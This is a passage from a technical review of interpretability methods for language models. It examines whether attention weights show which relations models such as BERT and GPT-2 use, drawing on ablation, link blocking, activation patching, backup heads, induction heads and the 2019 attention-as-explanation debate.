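The size of a head's weights is a poor guide to which heads to select, as it was in the model that Khan and colleagues studied. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues found little connection between a head's average weight and its importance for the task. In another study they review, heads with large weights on neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads for rare words were essential despite lower weights.

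A large attention weight can mean little when one head serves several relations. For example, a head that attends from every word to the verb can't separate subjects from objects. The signs are that the same head and direction rank near the top for several relations, or that the head's weights are just as large for tokens that lack the relation. Scoring the head on every token, including those without an annotated partner, reveals the problem. The remedy is to add information that separates the relations, such as the word's part of speech or a second head's weights, and to fit that combination on the selection data.

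## Testing whether the model uses the relation

A relation read from attention weights can match the annotation and beat every baseline even when the model's predictions don't depend on it. To test whether they do, researchers change part of the model's computation and check whether its predictions change. They can remove a whole head, block one token from attending to another, or replace a head's output with its output on a different input.

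Suppose a BERT head links objects to their verbs, and we hide the last word of "She ate the apple". If BERT uses the link, its predictions for the hidden word should depend on the information the head takes from "ate". The table lists tests for this dependence, from least to most precise.

| Test | In the example | If the guesses change | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the head | Replace its output at every position | The head matters here, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to verbs | Another head may have taken over |
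| Block one link | Stop the hidden position from attending to "ate" | The guesses depend on what that position takes directly from the verb | The verb may reach it through other heads or tokens |
| Patch the head | Insert the head's output from "She drove the car", with "car" hidden | If they move from foods to vehicles, the head carries the verb and BERT uses it | The head doesn't carry the verb, or other parts outweigh it |

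The intervention must come early enough in the network to affect the measured score, and some of Kendiukhov's gene-network ablations came too late. The test also needs a control, such as the same intervention on random heads in the same layers, because almost any damage to a network changes its output a little.

### Removing a head

Removing a head means replacing its output with something else, and the result depends on the replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input chosen at random.

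Replacing a head's output with zeros can give different results from replacing it with its average, because the later layers learned to work with the head's usual outputs. Suppose a head writes 10.2 into one entry of a token's vector when the verb is about food and 9.8 otherwise, and a later unit subtracts 10 and checks the sign. If the average, 10, replaces the head's output, the unit gets 0 and has no information about the verb. If zero replaces it, the unit gets −10, which is fifty times larger in magnitude than any value it received in training. The predictions may then collapse, mostly for reasons unrelated to the verb.

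In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and suspected this was why. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John went shopping, John handed the milk to" with "Mary". They measured performance by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's score before the softmax, and the difference averaged 3.56.

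Li and Janson (2024) compared replacements on the same task in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish deletion, which removes information about the input, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information, like the −10 in the example. To keep spoofing low, they replace a component's output with the constant a* that does the least damage. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. If g(a) is the average damage from a constant a, a random replacement A does average damage E[g(A)], which is at least g(a*) because an average can't be below the minimum.

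| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from the best constant as a share of this method's damage (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with replacing the names in the input | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Zeroing the output of a typical head or feed-forward block does about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant, and replacing it with its average does about three times as much, with the excess due to spoofing. The second row shows how well each method agrees with patching in outputs from the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. Zeroing agrees least with this more careful test, so it distorts the ranking of components as well as the size of their effects.

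If zeroing a head's output does a lot of damage but replacing it with its average does none, the head probably supplies something constant that later layers need. This result doesn't support the claim that the model uses a relation that varies between inputs. But averaging can miss a real effect if the reference inputs are too similar. In a set of sentences that all contain "ate", the average output of a verb head still encodes "ate". Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would still have encoded that one name occurs twice. Replacing the output with the best constant has the same weakness, since that constant is fitted to the task and can keep whatever all the inputs share.

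### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues traced the task in GPT-2 small to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. Removing all three lowered the performance measure by only 5%, because other heads, which Wang and colleagues call backup name movers, took over. Of the eight backups with the largest effect after the removal, only four had closely resembled name movers beforehand, and one had mostly attended to and copied "John", the wrong name.

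They suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, had made GPT-2 tolerate missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, although it may contribute in GPT-2. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the lost score for the most likely word. Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more, and the rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top word's score and lowered it less once the replaced layer had stopped raising it.

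Compensation is less reliable for single heads on ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much each head directly adds to the score of the correct next word, then how far the score fell when they replaced the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the network has compensated for 0.3. The network compensated on average for many heads in late layers, but the amount varied widely from word to word, and sometimes the score rose above its original level.

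Perhaps 30% of this compensation involves no other head. Before computing its predictions, the model rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Removing one head's contribution usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. This can even raise the correct word's score.

A null result from removing one head therefore shows that the model doesn't need that head, but the intact model may still use it. Removing every head that follows the relation is a stronger test, but as with the name movers, the backup heads may not follow the relation until the others are gone. Measuring what a head directly adds to the output, as Rushing and Nanda did, avoids this problem but misses heads that work by influencing other heads.

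### Blocking one link

To block a link, researchers set its score to minus infinity before the softmax, as next-token models do for later tokens. The link's weight becomes 0 and the other weights in the row grow. In the worked example at the start, the weight from "apple" to "ate" was 0.76. Blocking that link raises the weights on "She" and on "apple" itself from 0.10 to 0.42. If the predictions change, the cause could be the missing information from "ate" or the larger weights on the other tokens. Blocking a different link of similar weight gives a comparison. Researchers can instead set the weight to 0 after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged but makes the head's output smaller than usual.

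*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how language models recover from corrupted text, runs a related test on the weights of a whole head. It gives every visible token the same weight, so the fifth token puts 0.2 on each of the first five. The head still passes on the average of the value vectors, but it no longer selects tokens. If performance holds up with equal weights but drops when the head is removed, the head matters for something other than its links.

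A positive result from blocking, such as the one for nested brackets, is more specific than one from removing a head. But blocking can easily give a misleading null result. In "She ate the apple", "the" can take information from "ate" in an early layer and pass it on to "apple" later, so the information may still reach "apple" even if the direct link is blocked in every head and layer. In a next-token model, the block has to apply at the position before the predicted word, because the model makes its prediction there.

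### Patching in a changed input

Patching uses two inputs that differ only in the relation under test, such as the same sentence with different names. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the direction of patching determines what is tested. Inserting a component's activations from the changed input into the original run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Inserting its original activations into the changed run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

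The guide's example is the phrase "Nobel Peace". A head carries forward information about "Nobel", which a neuron needs together with "Peace". Corrupting the head, the neuron or the input words breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds all of them. Restoring the head alone doesn't help because "Peace" is still missing, so the sufficiency test finds only the neuron. If there is a backup head that can do the same job, corrupting one head changes nothing but restoring either one is enough, so only the sufficiency test finds them. Running both tests helps to tell these arrangements apart.

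Path patching is more precise still, because it changes only what one head sends to a particular later component. Wang and colleagues used it to find four heads that steer the name movers away from one of the names. When they changed what these heads sent to the name movers' queries, the name movers put more weight on "John" and less on "Mary". This shows why the name movers have their usual weights, which inspecting the weights could not have shown.

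More precise patching can also create an effect that the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when researchers patch a single direction in a vector instead of the whole vector. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 1 for input A and −1 for input B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 for both inputs, but would change the output if it were nonzero. Patching the direction (1, 1) from A into B changes B's vector from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This changes the output, although neither entry played any part in the model's normal behaviour. Patching the whole vector would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. Patching a head's complete output is therefore a safer way to test attention links.

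### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known case in which attention weights and interventions agree. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. At the second "Ada", an induction head attends to "Lovelace", the token that followed the first "Ada", and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records at each token which token came before it. "Lovelace" is therefore marked as preceded by "Ada", which matches the query from the second "Ada".

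An easy way to test the weights is to repeat a sequence of random tokens. The sequence has no grammar or meaning, so a head that still attends to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence must be following the repetition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also removed these heads from small models. The models became much worse at using earlier text to improve later predictions. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

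Wang and colleagues also found induction heads, but they began with path patching and then looked at attention. In GPT-2 small, they identified four heads that act at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John", and the other two attend to the word after it, which is the induction pattern. This second pair also behaved as induction heads on repeated random tokens, both in where they attended and in which token they favoured.

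In this task, however, patching showed that the heads pass on the position of the first "John" rather than copy the word after it, "went", which would be useless here. Changing this position signal in the heads with either attention pattern had at least 88% of the effect of patching the heads that steer the name movers. Changing only which name stood there had less than 8% of that effect. The weights correctly showed which earlier token the heads had found, but not how the model used it.

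Name mover heads show a similar limit. They put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name, and the more weight they put on a name, the more they raise its score (correlation above 0.81). But two other heads with the same attention pattern lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the model from being too confident. Judged by attention weights alone, both kinds of head would seem to follow the relation, and only an intervention reveals that they have opposite effects on the name's score.

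Later work has narrowed the claims about induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, distinguish them from function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that a few examples demonstrate. They found that learning from such examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. The claim that a model uses its induction heads is therefore better supported for copying a repeated sequence than for learning a task from examples, which is a separate prediction.

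### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. The case against rested on experiments with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use one attention layer to combine the words into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They shuffled the attention weights of trained models and often saw little change. For each text, they then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output nearly the same, and often found them. The original weights also agreed poorly with gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each word would alter the output.

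Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and checked when the model's decision changed. Removing the word with the largest weight usually did not change the decision, and ranking words by weight was often a poor way to choose which to remove first. Kadem and Zheng add that removing words with small weights sometimes did serious damage. Both studies suggest that a large weight is weak evidence that a word matters.

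Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. In a trained network, the same parameters compute the weights for every text, so the weights can't be changed freely for each one. A fair challenge therefore has to train a whole model that gives different weights but similar predictions across all the texts. They did this, then gave the weights of the original and the rival models to a simple classifier that looks at each word without its context. The original weights helped this classifier more, so they contained information about the words that the rival weights lacked. They also trained models with equal weights on every word. On some datasets these did about as well as models with learned weights, so those datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. They also argued that one explanation doesn't rule out others.

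Much of the dispute depends on what "explanation" means. Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with separating plausibility (whether an explanation makes sense to people) from faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model reached its decision). Jacovi and Goldberg later turned faithfulness into tests. Removing the parts identified as important should hurt performance, and removing the other parts should not. Kadem and Zheng point out that these tests assume each part's effect is independent of the rest, which backup heads violate.

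Jain and Wallace's results are good evidence that the weights alone don't show what a model's decision depends on. The simple classifier doesn't refute this, because weights can contain useful information about words even if the original network would have made the same decision without those weights. But Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that weights found separately for each text are little evidence of what a trained model could have done.

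These experiments tested the use claim, that the output depends on the weights. None of them tested a recovery claim, since the models learned from labels such as "positive" and nobody scored the weights against an annotation of which tokens belong together.

Even for the use claim, the results may not carry over fully to self-supervised models. Long reviews are repetitive, so moving attention weight from one word to another changes little. When a masked model has to identify the only sulphur in a reaction, few other tokens can supply the answer, so moving the weight should do more harm. That is a reason to run the intervention on the masked model itself.

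### Whether a head's role holds on other prompts

Even a careful intervention usually covers only one kind of input. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified on sentences that mention "Mary" again before the final clause. If the model worked only by discarding the repeated name, it should fail on these sentences, because both names occur more than once. The table gives the score difference between the right and wrong names for the full model and for a version that averages out everything outside the known set of heads and connections.

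| Sentences | Full model | Known heads and connections only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| "Mary" mentioned once more | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| "Mary" mentioned twice more | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The reduced version outperforms the full model on the new sentences, which it shouldn't if it describes how the model works. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which had removed every input to the heads that detect repeated names except the second "John". Because that is always the name to avoid, the ablation in effect gave the reduced model the answer. When the group repeated the search on the new sentences, it found the same heads, with 92% and 85% overlap in the connections between them. The heads' involvement therefore generalised, but the original explanation of how they work together did not.

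In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for heads that matter for arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. As a harder test, Quirke checked whether a head's output could carry an operation such as addition into another prompt.

In Qwen, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers to questions about clock times by 1.875, equivalent to cutting the probability to about 15% of its original value. The largest drop for any other kind of question was 0.486. Restoring the leading head's original output at the prompt positions reversed 82% of the ablation's effect. By the usual standards, the head had a clear role in time arithmetic.

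Quirke then took the head's output from a prompt about adding times and inserted it into one about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the inserted output came from a control prompt with the same operation as the target. The head had moved something general about the context, not the instruction to add. All eight heads and groups of heads that Quirke lists as passing the first tests failed this one.

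These results are limited because the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and because Quirke found important heads by zeroing them, which has the problems described above. Inserting a known task vector into a prompt that didn't specify the task raised success from 0.267 to 0.800, so the method can detect some transferable content. But the same vector couldn't override a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite task, which is closer to what the test of the heads required. A failed transfer also doesn't rule out that the model uses a head in the ordinary sense, because the head can supply the verb that a prediction needs even if its output makes sense only in the original sentence.

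*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied how irrelevant words in a prompt pull language models towards wrong answers. Removing heads identified with one relation also helped with others, especially related ones, while removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect or made things worse. The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. This complicates claims about a single relation, because the heads apparently do something more general than their selection suggested.

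In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by the evidence they need. An observation supports a claim of association, and an intervention supports a claim about its average effect on the tested prompts. A claim about what would have happened on a particular input under an intervention nobody ran needs further assumptions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The group judged each claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which writers use loosely, so the share depends on how literally those verbs are read.

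For a single head and a single input, the assumptions are easier to avoid than Joshi and colleagues suggest, because anyone with the model can rerun that input with the head removed. Their objection to calling a set of heads *the* mechanism is harder to answer, because patching can show that one set is enough to change a prediction, but other sets might be enough too, and we would have to test them to rule them out.
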